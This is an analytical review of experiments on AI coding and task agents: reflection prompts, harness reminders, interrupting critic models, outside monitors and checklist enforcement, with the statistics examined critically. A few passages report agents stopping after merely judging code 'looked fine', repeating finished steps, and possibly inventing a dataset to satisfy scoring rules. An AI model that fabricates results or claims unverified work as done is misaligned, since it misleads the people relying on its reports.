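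The agent in the comparison run was also told to reflect. Its prompt required it to write a side-by-side checklist before writing any file and to check that the files were consistent before running anything. Before changing a default value, it had to ask itself whether the task explicitly named that quantity. If the same error occurred three times, it had to change strategy. The experiment therefore tested whether a general instruction to reflect helps an agent that already has specific ones.

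The test could be repeated under the harder conditions in Shi and Zhang's other experiments. The agent solved 89 cases without the simulator's tutorials and 85 when limited to three runs of the simulator's tools, so either condition would leave more than 20 failures to repair. Reflecting before the first run might also reduce the number of repairs, but counting successes after up to ten tool runs wouldn't show this.

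### Reflection that can trigger a retry

Reflection may be more useful if the harness acts on its result. In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026) tried this with agents that listed the datasets mentioned in 50 research papers. All versions used the same 7-billion-parameter model and could list up to five datasets per paper.

One version of the agent followed a fixed sequence of steps. A second scored each result with simple rules and searched more of the paper if the score was too low, for example because it had found nothing. It could retry a step twice. A third kept the rules and retries and also had the model write a diagnosis of its result.

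| Version | Datasets listed | Listed with a link to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 158 | 19.0% |
| Rule-based reflection | 165 | 16.4% |
| Rule-based and model-based reflection | 168 | 18.5% |

The model's own diagnoses added only three datasets to the rule-based result. The comparison with the fixed sequence is less clear because the reflecting versions also had a memory of earlier papers. Rule-based reflection found 29 datasets that the fixed sequence had missed, but it missed 22 that the fixed sequence had found. Each version ran only once, so some of these gains and losses may be ordinary variation between runs.

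Zhang and colleagues had no complete answer key, so a longer list isn't necessarily a better one. The rules could also encourage mistakes. In one case, the agent found no datasets in a mathematical paper about decision processes. This counted as a failure under the rules, so the agent had to search twice more, and it still found none. The paper may not use any datasets, in which case a less cautious agent might have invented one to satisfy the rules.

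A better diagnosis may not help if the agent can't act on it. In another case, the agent correctly noted that it had read mostly the abstract and introduction, and recommended looking at the sections on experiments, but it had no tool for opening a particular section.

### Reminders, and training a model to do without them

The harness can also wait for a specific problem and then tell the agent how to respond. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, built a system of this kind for coding agents. Luo and colleagues call the messages reminders, though many are directives. After each tool result, the harness chooses a message as follows:

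1. It checks the result against ten fixed rules. If an edit failed because the text to replace occurs in several places, for example, the reminder tells the agent to include more of the surrounding code.
2. A judge model reads the recent part of the run and looks for 22 less obvious problems, such as editing a neighbouring file without evidence that the bug is there. It has to be at least 90% confident.
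3. The harness removes repeats and limits the number of reminders per task. If nothing qualifies, it adds nothing.
4. It places any remaining reminder directly after the tool result, where it applies only to the agent's next decision.

With reminders from the harness that identified a problem and named the next step, the average success rate of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, rose from 36.6% to 39.2% across three versions of SWE-bench. In a separate test on 200 tasks, the model did what the reminder asked only 45.8% of the time, so it often failed to act on a problem even when the harness had already found it.

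Luo and colleagues then trained the model to act as if it had received reminders. They began with 8,000 successful coding runs and 2,000 examples of following reminders. In the final stage, the model attempted tasks without reminders. If it succeeded, it learned to imitate its own run. If it failed, a copy of the model read the same run with suitable reminders inserted, and training moved the original towards the copy's choices. For a failed run, the quantity to minimise is in essence

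$$\sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid h_t, r_t)\big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the text up to a given point, $r_t$ is the set of reminders that apply at that point, and each $\pi$ is a model's probabilities for the next token. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when the student, without the reminders, assigns the same probabilities as the teacher with them.

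| Training so far, all tested without reminders | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 44.4% |
| Successful coding runs | 39.3% | 47.9% |
| Also examples of following reminders | 41.6% | 50.5% |
| Also the final stage | 47.9% | 55.9% |

The fully trained 4B model solved more tasks without reminders than the untrained one did with them. But no version went through the final training stage without reminders, so part of the 6.3-point gain from that stage may come from the model imitating its own successes.

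Reminders still helped the 4B model after it was trained on examples of following them. It complied with 77.1% of reminders, and they raised its success rate by 4.9 points, more than they had before training. That gain includes the effect of an extra kind of reminder, which summarises the final test results of a failed attempt. A developer wouldn't normally have the benchmark's tests, so the gain in ordinary use could be smaller.

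### Do newer models reflect unasked?

Shi and Zhang suggest that their instruction had no effect because current models already reread and check their work. They infer this from the equal scores and didn't count how often the agent checked its files without the instruction.

The evidence from simpler tasks is better. On Tsui's benchmark of planted errors, adding the cue "Wait" raised Qwen3-14B's score from 11.7% to 86.8% with its reasoning mode off. Reasoning models had little need for the cue, and Qwen3-14B scored 84.3% without it when its reasoning mode was on.

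*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracked an open model, OLMo-3, through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The researchers gave it partly written solutions, some with a planted error, and looked for signs of revision in the next two sentences. The published figures imply that these signs appeared after about 57% of the faulty passages before training and 78% after. For passages without an error, the share rose only from 34.7% to 37.8%. The model had become better at reacting to errors without a prompt, though it still often wrote "wait" when nothing was wrong.

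In the same study, the trained model changed no more values when researchers inserted "Wait," into its reasoning than when they inserted "Next,", which casts some doubt on whether the word itself matters. Tsui did not test a neutral word for comparison, so part of the benefit on that benchmark may come from making the model continue at all.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents played a game in which they could help one another at a loss to themselves. Without a reflection module, two models with strong reasoning, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode, still cooperated almost all the time, while Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B stopped cooperating entirely. But GPT-4o-mini, which has no built-in reasoning mode, still cooperated more than 90% of the time, so reasoning ability doesn't fully explain which models needed the module. The module also stored memories, and losing those may have mattered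 more than losing the reflection.

Redundancy, where a model already does what the prompt asks, can't explain all the results on agents. A redundant prompt should make no difference, but GPT-5 scored 5.2 points lower on retail tasks and 8.7 points lower on airline tasks when it had to think before each step. A null result also doesn't show that a model was already reflecting well. The models Huang tested gained nothing from reflection because they filled in the check without finding anything.

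Newer models also have less room to improve. Steel.dev's *tau bench* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 79.3% on a verified set of airline tasks, so it could gain at most 20.7 points, less than the 25 points that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained from the think tool and its prompt. To separate this limit from the effect of newer models already checking their own work, an experimenter would have to give older and newer models the same prompt on tasks that both often fail, and count the checks each makes without the prompt.

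## Does it help when a second model interrupts the agent?

A second model can watch an agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. The agent doesn't have to stop at every step, and the second model may notice a problem the agent missed. Results range from large gains to losses of more than 30 percentage points. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether the second model can tell when an interruption will help, which is harder than telling when the agent will fail.

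### Questions at risky moments

Chain-Pattern Interrupt (CPI) pauses an agent at points of uncertainty or danger and has it re-evaluate its work with an outside "mentor" before continuing. It is meant for long tasks in which a small early misunderstanding leads to a chain of errors. The MURST Initiative published an evaluation of CPI, *Do AI Agents Need Mentors?*, in August 2025.

Developers can use the method through Vibe Check, a free tool that connects to coding agents. The agent sends its goal and plan to another model, by default one of Google's Gemini models, which returns questions. During planning, the questions cover the user's intent, alternatives and basic assumptions. During the work, they cover whether the agent is still following the plan, and at the end they cover missed cases. An agent fixing the login bug might first have to answer "Did the user ask for a new password system,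 or only for a login that refuses empty passwords?"

The evaluation used two adversarial scenarios, one about debugging and one about conflicting priorities. Over 153 runs, the success rate rose from 27% without CPI to 54% with it. The share of runs with harmful actions fell from about 83% to 42%, according to Vibe Check's documentation.

The statistical evidence is weaker than these percentages make it look. A rise from 27% to 54% multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by about 3.2, but the study's pooled odds ratio is only 1.98. The study also reports a value of 0.099 from the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the two groups within each scenario before combining the results. If that is the p-value, as it appears to be, the gain isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The pooled ratio could be lower because more of the runs with CPI came from an easier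 scenario, in which case the raw percentages overstate the effect.

Repeating two scenarios 153 times also provides little evidence about other tasks. Both scenarios contained the kind of traps CPI is designed to catch, such as misleading suggestions, and agents without it failed 73% of the time. By the break-even rule, the same questions could help less, or even do harm, on ordinary work where most runs succeed.

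Comparing runs with and without CPI doesn't show which part of it helped. The agent gets a pause, another turn, and the view of a second model that may be more capable. A control could have the same second model ask an irrelevant question at the same points. The agent's instructions may matter too. Vibe Check's *Agent Prompting Strategies* tells developers to instruct the agent to treat the tool as an equal collaborator or a stand-in for the user, because agents otherwise tend to treat its questions as just more data.

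Pruthvi Bhat, who created the tool, belongs to the initiative that published the study. The tool's page advertises the study's results next to its count of about 35,000 installs, and its recommendation to interrupt 10% to 20% of steps also comes from the study. MURST released the test code and logs, so other researchers can check the work. The tool now gets only maintenance updates.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

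In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested interruptions on a wider range of tasks. They trained a small critic model on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labelled by whether the run eventually succeeded. On tasks it hadn't seen, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of rating a randomly chosen failing case as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one.

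The critic then monitored three agents and could interrupt each run up to three times, normally when it estimated the risk of failure at above 60%. In the rollback version, the software undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. In the append version, the action stood, but the software added a message that the critic predicted failure and that the agent should reconsider. Each version ran with the critic's raw risk estimates and with estimates adjusted to be less overconfident, making four set-ups.

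The agents attempted 100 questions from HotpotQA, 202 simulated household tasks from AlfWorld, and 30 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that have to search the web and use other tools. The table gives average success over two or three runs.

| Benchmark | Agent | Without the critic | With the critic, range over four set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
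| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| AlfWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| AlfWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| AlfWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

No setup improved any agent on HotpotQA or GAIA. With rollback and the raw estimates, MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 points on HotpotQA, while GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3%.

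The best result was Qwen's gain of 2.8 points on the household tasks (p = 0.014). This was one of four set-ups tested on the same agent and benchmark. If the p-value doesn't already account for that, the usual correction for multiple tests would leave the gain just short of significance. Vasudev and colleagues treat the result as a sign of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate.

### How an interruption rescues or derails a run

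An interruption can lead an agent to do more research and correct a wrong answer. When asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, Qwen first gave the wrong name. After three interruptions, it researched further and found that the answer was Seals.

The same interruptions can also derail a run that was going well. In one run, Qwen immediately identified "gweilo" as the Cantonese slang term for Westerners that can mean "ghost man". After three interruptions, it changed its answer to Chinese characters, although the question called for the English term. In another run, it identified the star of the series *Roseanne* who appears in the film *Scream 2*, but an interruption led it to search, the search triggered another interruption, and it ran out of steps without giving an answer.

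This last kind of failure explains much of MiniMax's large drop in performance. On HotpotQA, the share of its runs ending without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. The agents had only 15 actions per task, so a harness that reserved the last action for an answer might have prevented some of these failures.

The break-even rule for single answers also applies to whole runs. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, $r$ the share of those failures that the interruptions rescue, and $d$ the share of successes that they derail. Interruptions raise success when

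$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

Vasudev and colleagues suggest checking the condition in a pilot before using a critic. A developer runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic, estimates the three rates, and deploys the critic only if the failure rate is safely above the threshold.

In the pilot on 50 household tasks, Qwen failed about 89% of the time. The critic turned about 12% of the failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures, so it would help only if Qwen failed more than about 82% of the time ($0.56/0.68$). At those rates the net gain would be about 4.5 percentage points, close to the 4.7 measured with rollback. On the full set of 202 tasks, rollback gained only 2.1 points.

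As with single answers, the rule predicts results on new tasks only if the rates are similar on those tasks. A pilot of 50 tasks can reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but it can't reliably distinguish a three-point gain from a three-point loss. The 56% figure from the household pilot is based on only about 16 successful runs, because successes were rare.

The timing of the interruptions also mattered. All the losses that Vasudev and colleagues traced came from runs in which the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. They recommend not interrupting before the third step and estimate that this recovers 2 to 3 points. In a test on HotpotQA, a rule that allowed interruptions only after step 5 scored 53.0%, compared with 51.0% for the critic at its normal threshold. Both scores were below the 57.0% that Qwen reached without interruptions.

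Waiting had the opposite effect on the household tasks. When interruptions came only late in the run, Qwen's success rate was 4.3% with rollback and 5.8% with the added message, so the gain disappeared. One plausible reason is that early interruptions disrupt few good starts when an agent usually fails. A wrong first plan may also be easier to correct while the agent still has steps left.

### Predicting failure and predicting benefit

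Vasudev and colleagues conclude that an agent's response to interruptions matters more than the critic's accuracy. Increasing the critic's size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters didn't improve its AUROC. However, their results suggest that false alarms caused much of the harm from interruptions.

In one set of 100 HotpotQA tasks, Qwen solved 58 on its own. The critic interrupted it at least three times on 78 tasks, so at least 36 of those were tasks Qwen had solved on its own. Interrupting at random, about as often as the critic did, gave a success rate of 49.0%, two points below the critic's in that comparison. A critic that was good at identifying failing runs should have beaten random interruptions by much more.

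The high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because it measures how well a critic ranks cases by risk, not how many alarms it raises at a given threshold. False alarms also add up over a run. A critic that wrongly objects to 5% of the steps in good runs will interrupt 54% of good 15-step runs at least once ($1 - 0.95^{15}$).

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated what a perfect critic could achieve by interrupting only runs that would otherwise fail. Success on HotpotQA would rise by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. They take this as evidence that predicting failures better would help little. But a perfect critic would turn MiniMax's actual loss of 26 points into a gain of 4.

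Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would raise success by 11.0 points for Qwen and MiniMax and 6.7 for GLM, but this requires knowing which result is right. When the critic had to choose between one successful and one failed run, it picked the successful one on 7 of 11 tasks for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

The 11 points for Qwen also mean that about 11 tasks in 100 fail on one run and succeed on another without any interruption. Several of the critic's 7 rescues on the set of 100 tasks, and some of its 11 derailments, may therefore be due to chance.

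The paper's pooled counts for HotpotQA and GAIA don't match its success rates. The counts show 58 rescues and 13 derailments for GLM, and 66 rescues and 31 derailments for Qwen. Those would be clear gains, but neither agent's success rate improved on either benchmark. The success rates are better evidence because they compare outcomes directly.

More detailed feedback didn't reliably help. In another version, the agent's own model wrote an explanation specific to the task and the action in question. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% with the standard message to 54.0% with the explanation, still below its 57.0% without interruptions. MiniMax's success rate fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%.

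To decide whether to interrupt, a critic needs to compare the agent's chance of success after an interruption with its chance if it carries on. Predicting failure is not enough, because the agent may be about to fail on a task that no question could help it solve, or be slightly off course in a way that a short remark would correct.

### When the critic shares the mistake

A second model can interrupt an agent at the right moment but ask the wrong question. *Let It Go* describes a failure called narrative lock-in, in which an agent treats a fluent, consistent explanation as established fact. The explanation becomes part of the agent's record of the task and affects how it interprets new evidence and what it does next.

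Suppose the agent working on the login bug decides that an outdated cache is letting empty passwords through. It clears the cache, the test still fails, and it concludes that there must be a second cache. A critic that reads this record may ask "Have you cleared every cache?", which accepts the false premise that a cache is the cause. It would be better to ask "What evidence shows that a cache is involved?" The agent can make the same mistake when it reflects on its own work or responds to a correction from the user.

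*Let It Go* proposes Nexus, a system that keeps a record separate from the agent's account. One part logs what the agent did, another keeps a structured description of the task's state, and a "Mentor" looks for claims that don't match the evidence. In the login example, the log would show that clearing the cache had changed nothing.

The researchers tried to induce lock-in across eight kinds of task with four models. In preliminary results, they could reproduce it, and Nexus could reduce the time agents spent on the wrong path. Because the researchers triggered the failure deliberately, the experiments don't measure how often it happens in ordinary work.

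Vibe Check can have this problem because the agent describes its own plan to the mentor. Under Vibe Check's instructions, the agent should include the user's full request. The list of planned improvements includes a suggestion to add the last five to ten tool calls, so the mentor could compare the agent's account with the tool results.

Interrupting an agent may not help even when the interruption provides good evidence. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested single reasoning models, without an agent's tools, by giving them new information partway through their reasoning. About 80% of the errors that followed came from "self-doubt", in which the model fails to validate and use the new information.

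### An outside monitor compared with self-monitoring

The experiments so far compare interruptions with no interruptions, so they can't show whether the monitor needs to be a separate model. *Supervising Ralph Wiggum* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2026) tested this more directly. Agents had to design a battery pack with as much capacity as possible while fitting it in a given space and keeping it at or below 60°C. Software checked every design, and each agent could try up to 30.

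They compared three systems, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro:

- In the plain loop, the agent received the test results and tried again until it had a valid design that it thought it couldn't meaningfully improve. Programmers call this a Ralph Wiggum loop, after a character in *The Simpsons*.
- In the self-monitoring loop, the agent also saw a summary of its progress. It had to judge whether it was improving, stalling or getting worse, identify what was holding the design back, and think of a strategy for the next attempt.
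- In the Co-Regulation Design Agentic Loop (CRDAL), a separate agent made the same kind of assessment and sent the design agent a strategic suggestion.

Each system worked on the problem 30 times. Capacity is in ampere-hours (Ah).

| System | Runs with a valid design | Average capacity | Median capacity | Average number of designs tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 29 of 30 | 49.3 Ah | 50.0 Ah | 14.9 |
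| Self-monitoring | 29 of 30 | 54.1 Ah | 50.0 Ah | 18.8 |
| Outside monitor (CRDAL) | 30 of 30 | 70.9 Ah | 72.5 Ah | 19.6 |

The outside monitor raised capacity significantly over both self-monitoring and the plain loop. The difference between those two wasn't significant, which fits the weak results of most instructions to reflect.

The designs suggest how the monitor helped. An agent whose battery gets too hot can leave more space between the cells, but then fewer cells fit. It can also add cells in parallel, so that each one carries less current. The heat from a cell is

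$$Q = I^2R$$

where $I$ is the current through the cell and $R$ its resistance. With twice as many cells in parallel, each carries half the current and produces a quarter of the heat, and the pack also gains capacity. More than half of the designs with the outside monitor (16 of 30) had over 3,024 cells, compared with 2 of 29 from the plain loop and 6 of 29 with self-monitoring.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the outside monitor improved designs without using significantly more resources, which they measure by the number of designs tried. That number was about 31% higher than in the plain loop, a difference that would have been significant without the correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.023, with a corrected threshold of 0.017). The measure also leaves out the monitor's own computation. But extra attempts alone probably don't explain the improvement, because the self-monitoring agent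 tried almost as many designs and improved little.

The monitor made suggestions as well as assessments, so the experiment doesn't show that questions alone would have worked. It also doesn't show that the monitor needs to be a different model, because both agents used the same one. Xu and colleagues suggest that the monitor's messages may have acted as fresh reminders that kept the design agent's attention on what mattered. A control in which the monitor sent only a neutral summary would help test this explanation.

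Bad advice may also have done less harm here than in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments. The monitor gave advice only after the design agent had completed a design and software had tested it, and the agent could look back at all its earlier designs. A poor suggestion might waste one of 30 attempts, whereas an interrupted question-answering agent could lose a correct answer altogether. The study covers only one model and one design problem, so it's unclear how far the result applies elsewhere.

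### Training a model to interrupt

In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to interrupt an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. They trained the model using the results of its own interventions. In a typical mistake, the agent kept searching for a film after its first search had already found the actress it needed.

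After each step, the steering model reads the goal and the agent's work so far, then makes a quick yes-or-no judgment about whether to intervene. If the probability it assigns to "yes" exceeds an adjustable threshold, it usually reasons for longer and writes an intervention. Otherwise, the agent usually continues without interruption.

For training, the researchers took moments from earlier runs and had the steering model try several interventions at each. They let the agent finish the task several times after every intervention, and also several times without one. The priority of a moment $s$ is the average difference that intervening made:

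$$q(s) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\left|\bar{R}_{s,j} - b_s\right|$$

Here $G$ is the number of interventions tried, $\bar{R}_{s,j}$ is the average score after intervention $j$, and $b_s$ is the average score without one. The quick judgment learns to rank moments by this priority. The formula ignores whether an intervention raised or lowered the score, so a second part of the training teaches the model to write interventions that raise it.

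Shen and colleagues compared steering with two other uses of the same model: planning beforehand and checking the answer afterwards. They tested each on seven sets of questions, before and after training. They scored answers with F1, which here measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, from 0 to 100. Without supervision, the agent scored 42.7 and took 6.4 turns per task.

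| Type of supervision | Score before training | Score after training | Agent's turns per task after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning beforehand | 43.7 | 45.9 | 8.8 |
| Checking afterwards | 41.6 | 44.9 | 6.8 |
| Steering during the task | 44.5 | 49.4 | 6.2 |

The trained steering model raised scores by 6.7 points while intervening an average of 0.93 times per task. Without further training, it also improved three agents it hadn't worked with before, by 5.9 to 15.8 points. On harder questions with live web search, average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 36.3% on the Frames benchmark and from 16.8% to 23.8% on GAIA, but stayed at 49.5% on xBench-DeepSearch.

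All of these agents used small, older models. The steering model, Qwen3-8B, is stronger than the Qwen2.5-7B agent it was trained on, so it may partly have been solving the task for the agent. Having Qwen3-8B do the searching itself would help test this. Steering improved results more than planning or checking with the same model did, which is better evidence that intervening during the task helped.

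How often to interrupt depends on how good the interruptions are. The trained model's gain rose to 17.1 points when it interrupted most often, though at that frequency the steering model may have been directing much of the search. Each interruption contributed most when there were few of them.

Shen and colleagues had the steering model review the messages that five agents with different roles passed to one another. Before training, it lowered the score by 1.0 point when it intervened on about a quarter of the agents' turns. When it had to intervene on every message, it lowered the score by 7.1 points, and the number of turns per task rose from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, it raised the score by 3.9 and 5.3 points in the same two settings.

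## Do checklists make agents finish what they were asked to do?

A developer can write a checklist's items in advance, so a checklist doesn't need a second model to judge when to interrupt, as the monitors in the previous experiments did. But showing an agent an accurate list of finished and remaining work has helped only somewhat. Agents have usually done better when the harness included a message explaining what the list meant for their next step, or rejected their work until a check passed.

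### Displaying, directing and enforcing

Suppose the agent fixing the login bug has three things to do: refuse empty passwords, refuse requests with no password field, and keep existing logins working. The harness can display this list, with the first item ticked, and let the agent decide what to do next. It can also turn an unfinished item into a directive, such as "You haven't tested a missing password field. Test it now." Or it can enforce the list by rejecting the agent's report that it has finished until the tests for all three items pass.

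*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared these approaches using the same models and tasks. The agent managed a purchasing project. It first read a brief with a plan of 5 to 18 steps, such as asking suppliers for quotations and choosing a vendor. Some steps had to wait for others. Over the next 44 turns, a scripted user asked for the steps out of order and changed the plan midway, cancelling one step.

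The script also tested the agent's record-keeping. The user twice asked for a step that still had to wait for another, and twice mentioned a finished step as though it were new. The user also asked once about the cancelled step and once told the agent to redo a finished step.

The agent carried out a step by writing a line with the step's code, which appeared only in the brief, and a work-order number, which changed with every request. Software could then check what the agent had done by exact matching, so no model had to grade it. An episode counted as a success only if the agent did everything it should have and nothing else. With a checklist for a 10-step plan, the model Qwen3-235B handled 95.6% of the scored turns correctly, but each episode had 16 of them, and it failed 45% of episodes.

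Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of the agent:

- The transcript version had only the brief and the conversation so far.
- The checklist version also received an accurate list of every step's status in each turn.
- In the directive version, the harness worked out which step the user meant and added one line, for example that the agent should do the step now or that it was already done.
- The enforcement version received the same directives, but the harness also refused to record any step that was cancelled, blocked or already done.

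In the directive and enforcement versions, the agent's own model turned the brief into a record that the harness kept outside the prompt. A step counted as done only when the agent had written a valid line for it, regardless of whether the agent said it was done.

The table gives success rates for 10-step plans, with 128 episodes for each figure. "Reasoning" means the model reasoned at length before each turn.

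| Version | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning, lenient scoring | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 79% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 90% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B succeeded significantly more often with each stronger use of the list. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B gained from directives and enforcement, but its gain from the checklist could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the purchasing project with a 15-step software release, the checklist didn't help Qwen3-235B, which succeeded 44% of the time with the checklist and 48% with the transcript. Its success rate was 78% with directives and 93% with enforcement.

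The 98% for enforcement reflects the harness more than the agent, since a simple script that remembered nothing and tried to carry out every request scored 99% behind the same gate. This kind of gate can block wrong steps but can't make the agent take the right ones, and most of the remaining failures were necessary steps the agent didn't take.

The directives named the step the user meant and included an instruction for handling it. Adding only the name of the step to the checklist lowered Qwen3-235B's success to 34%, so for this model the gain came from the instruction. This fits the forecasting experiment described earlier, in which naming a problem added little unless a suitable action followed. Success also fell, from 84% to 39%, when the harness put the directives in the system prompt instead of the user's message.

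### Repeating a finished step

One episode shows how a checklist can fail. In turn 15, the agent obtained an insurance certificate, which was step 10 of the plan. In turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work-order number, but didn't ask it to redo anything. The brief said to do each step once, so the agent should only have confirmed that it already had the certificate.

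The agent repeated the step when it had only the transcript. It also repeated the step when it had a checklist that marked it "DONE", after writing that the step was already marked as done and that it would proceed. The agent that received a directive replied that the work was complete and did nothing further. In the enforcement version, the agent cited the old work order, so the harness had nothing to block.

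To find out why this happens, Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 such moments from Qwen3-235B's transcript runs and changed one thing at a time. The model repeated the finished step in 21% of replies with the transcript alone, 10% with the checklist and 1% with a directive. In 42 of the 52 repeats they examined, the model never mentioned that the step was done. It confirmed that the earlier steps this one depended on were complete, then went ahead without checking whether the step was still needed.

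Changing the user's message to a request to confirm that the step "has been taken care of" raised the rate of repeats from 21% to 35%. The model usually wrote that the step was complete and then added a line with the new work-order number as a kind of receipt. That line counted as doing the step again. When the agent acted through tools instead of written lines, the same request made little difference (8%, compared with 9%). A question can therefore accidentally trigger an action if the agent acts by writing text.

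### What changes the ranking

The scoring rule accounts for part of the checklist's poor result. Sometimes the agent refused a request but quoted the step's code and work-order number in its refusal, and the main scoring rule counted this as doing the step. Under a more lenient rule that counted it as a refusal, the checklist's success rate rose from 55% to 79%. For the 10-step plans, neither the difference between checklist and directives nor the one between directives and enforcement was statistically significant under the lenient rule.

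The version with tools avoids this problem, because an agent can't call a tool just by mentioning it. In 50 episodes of that version, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 34% with the transcript, 62% with the checklist, 96% with directives and 98% with enforcement. The large gap between displaying the checklist and directing the agent therefore seems real, while enforcement added little.

The agent did better with a list it kept itself than with the accurate checklist. Its instructions were to write a status line whenever a step changed, and the harness showed those lines back to it without checking them. With its own list, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70% of 10-step episodes and 79% of 15-step episodes, compared with 55% and 59% with the accurate checklist. With its own list, it still repeated 21 to 27 finished steps per 128 episodes.

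Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down a status influences the model more than reading one. In support of this, deleting the model's own earlier reply about a step in the replayed moments raised the rate of repeats from 21% to 79%. However, the model had to process about 50% more text in the 15-step episodes when it kept the list. Under the lenient scoring, the agent's own list was no longer significantly better than an accurate checklist shown only in the current turn.

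When the model reasoned before each turn, its success rate on 10-step plans was 80% with either the transcript or the checklist, and none of the remaining gaps between neighbouring versions was significant. On a harder set of 15-step plans, the checklist raised the reasoning model's success rate from 63% to 88%. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes when the brief didn't say that each step should be done only once. After a sentence saying so was added, it succeeded in all 32 from the transcript alone. A developer may get more from stating a rule clearly at the start than from tracking it with a checklist.

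Directives and enforcement also depend on the harness matching each request to the right step. When another model reworded the user's messages, the harness matched about 2% of the tested requests to the wrong step. For example, it matched "the major equipment acquisition" to a step other than placing the main equipment order. These errors lowered success from 92% to 58% with directives and from 100% to 78% with enforcement, while the checklist version stayed at about 61%. The agent usually interpreted the new wording correctly, but it followed the harness when the harness reported that the step was already done.

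Errors in the record had a similar effect. In 12 episodes, the only error Zhang and colleagues introduced was marking an unfinished step as done, and all 12 failed. Occasionally ignoring instructions gives an agent some protection from bad ones, which a perfectly obedient agent lacks.

Results on two outside benchmarks were more mixed than in the purchasing project. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark in the think-tool experiments, the harness turned the airline's policy into rules and blocked changes that broke them. Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, a gain of 15 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 26). But it reached 52% when the harness displayed the information without blocking anything, and 49% when the harness gave a warning the agent could override, so most of the gain may not require enforcement. Qwen3.6-35B rarely tried to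 make forbidden changes, and blocking them made no difference to its results.

PM-Bench tests whether the agent notices from ordinary text that it is time to do something it planned earlier. Displaying the record worked best for Qwen3-235B, scoring 0.77, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for directives and enforcement. For Qwen3.6-35B, the checklist and directives both scored 0.72, while enforcing the harness's judgment about what was due scored 0.55, below the 0.63 for the transcript alone. The harness blocked about 22 of the agent's choices per run, 17 of which were correct. A harness can easily look up whether a step is finished, but deciding whether a remark calls for action requires judgment that is difficult for the agent itself.

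### Checks when the agent tries to finish

A harness can use a checklist only when the agent reports that it has finished, instead of tracking every step. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how LangChain, which makes software for building agents, did this with its coding agent. The agent's most common failure was to write a solution, reread the code, decide that it looked fine and stop. So LangChain added a check that stops the agent when it tries to exit and reminds it to verify its work against the task.

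The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8% to 66.5% with the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex. But LangChain also told the agent to plan, write tests and run them, gave it a map of the folders and tools, warned it about time limits, and varied how much it reasoned at different stages. Trivedy doesn't report a result with only the closing checklist removed.

Some of the other changes could have had a large effect. When the agent used the highest level of reasoning throughout, it often ran out of time and scored 53.9%, compared with 63.6% at the next level down. LangChain also developed its changes by studying failed runs on the benchmark, and Trivedy reports no separate set of test tasks, so part of the gain may be specific to those 89 tasks.

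LangChain's harness also warns the agent about loops. It counts the edits to each file and, after a set number, suggests that the agent reconsider its approach. In some runs, the agent had tried more than ten small variations of the same broken fix. Trivedy notes that the agent may carry on anyway if it thinks it is right, and gives no separate figure for this warning either.

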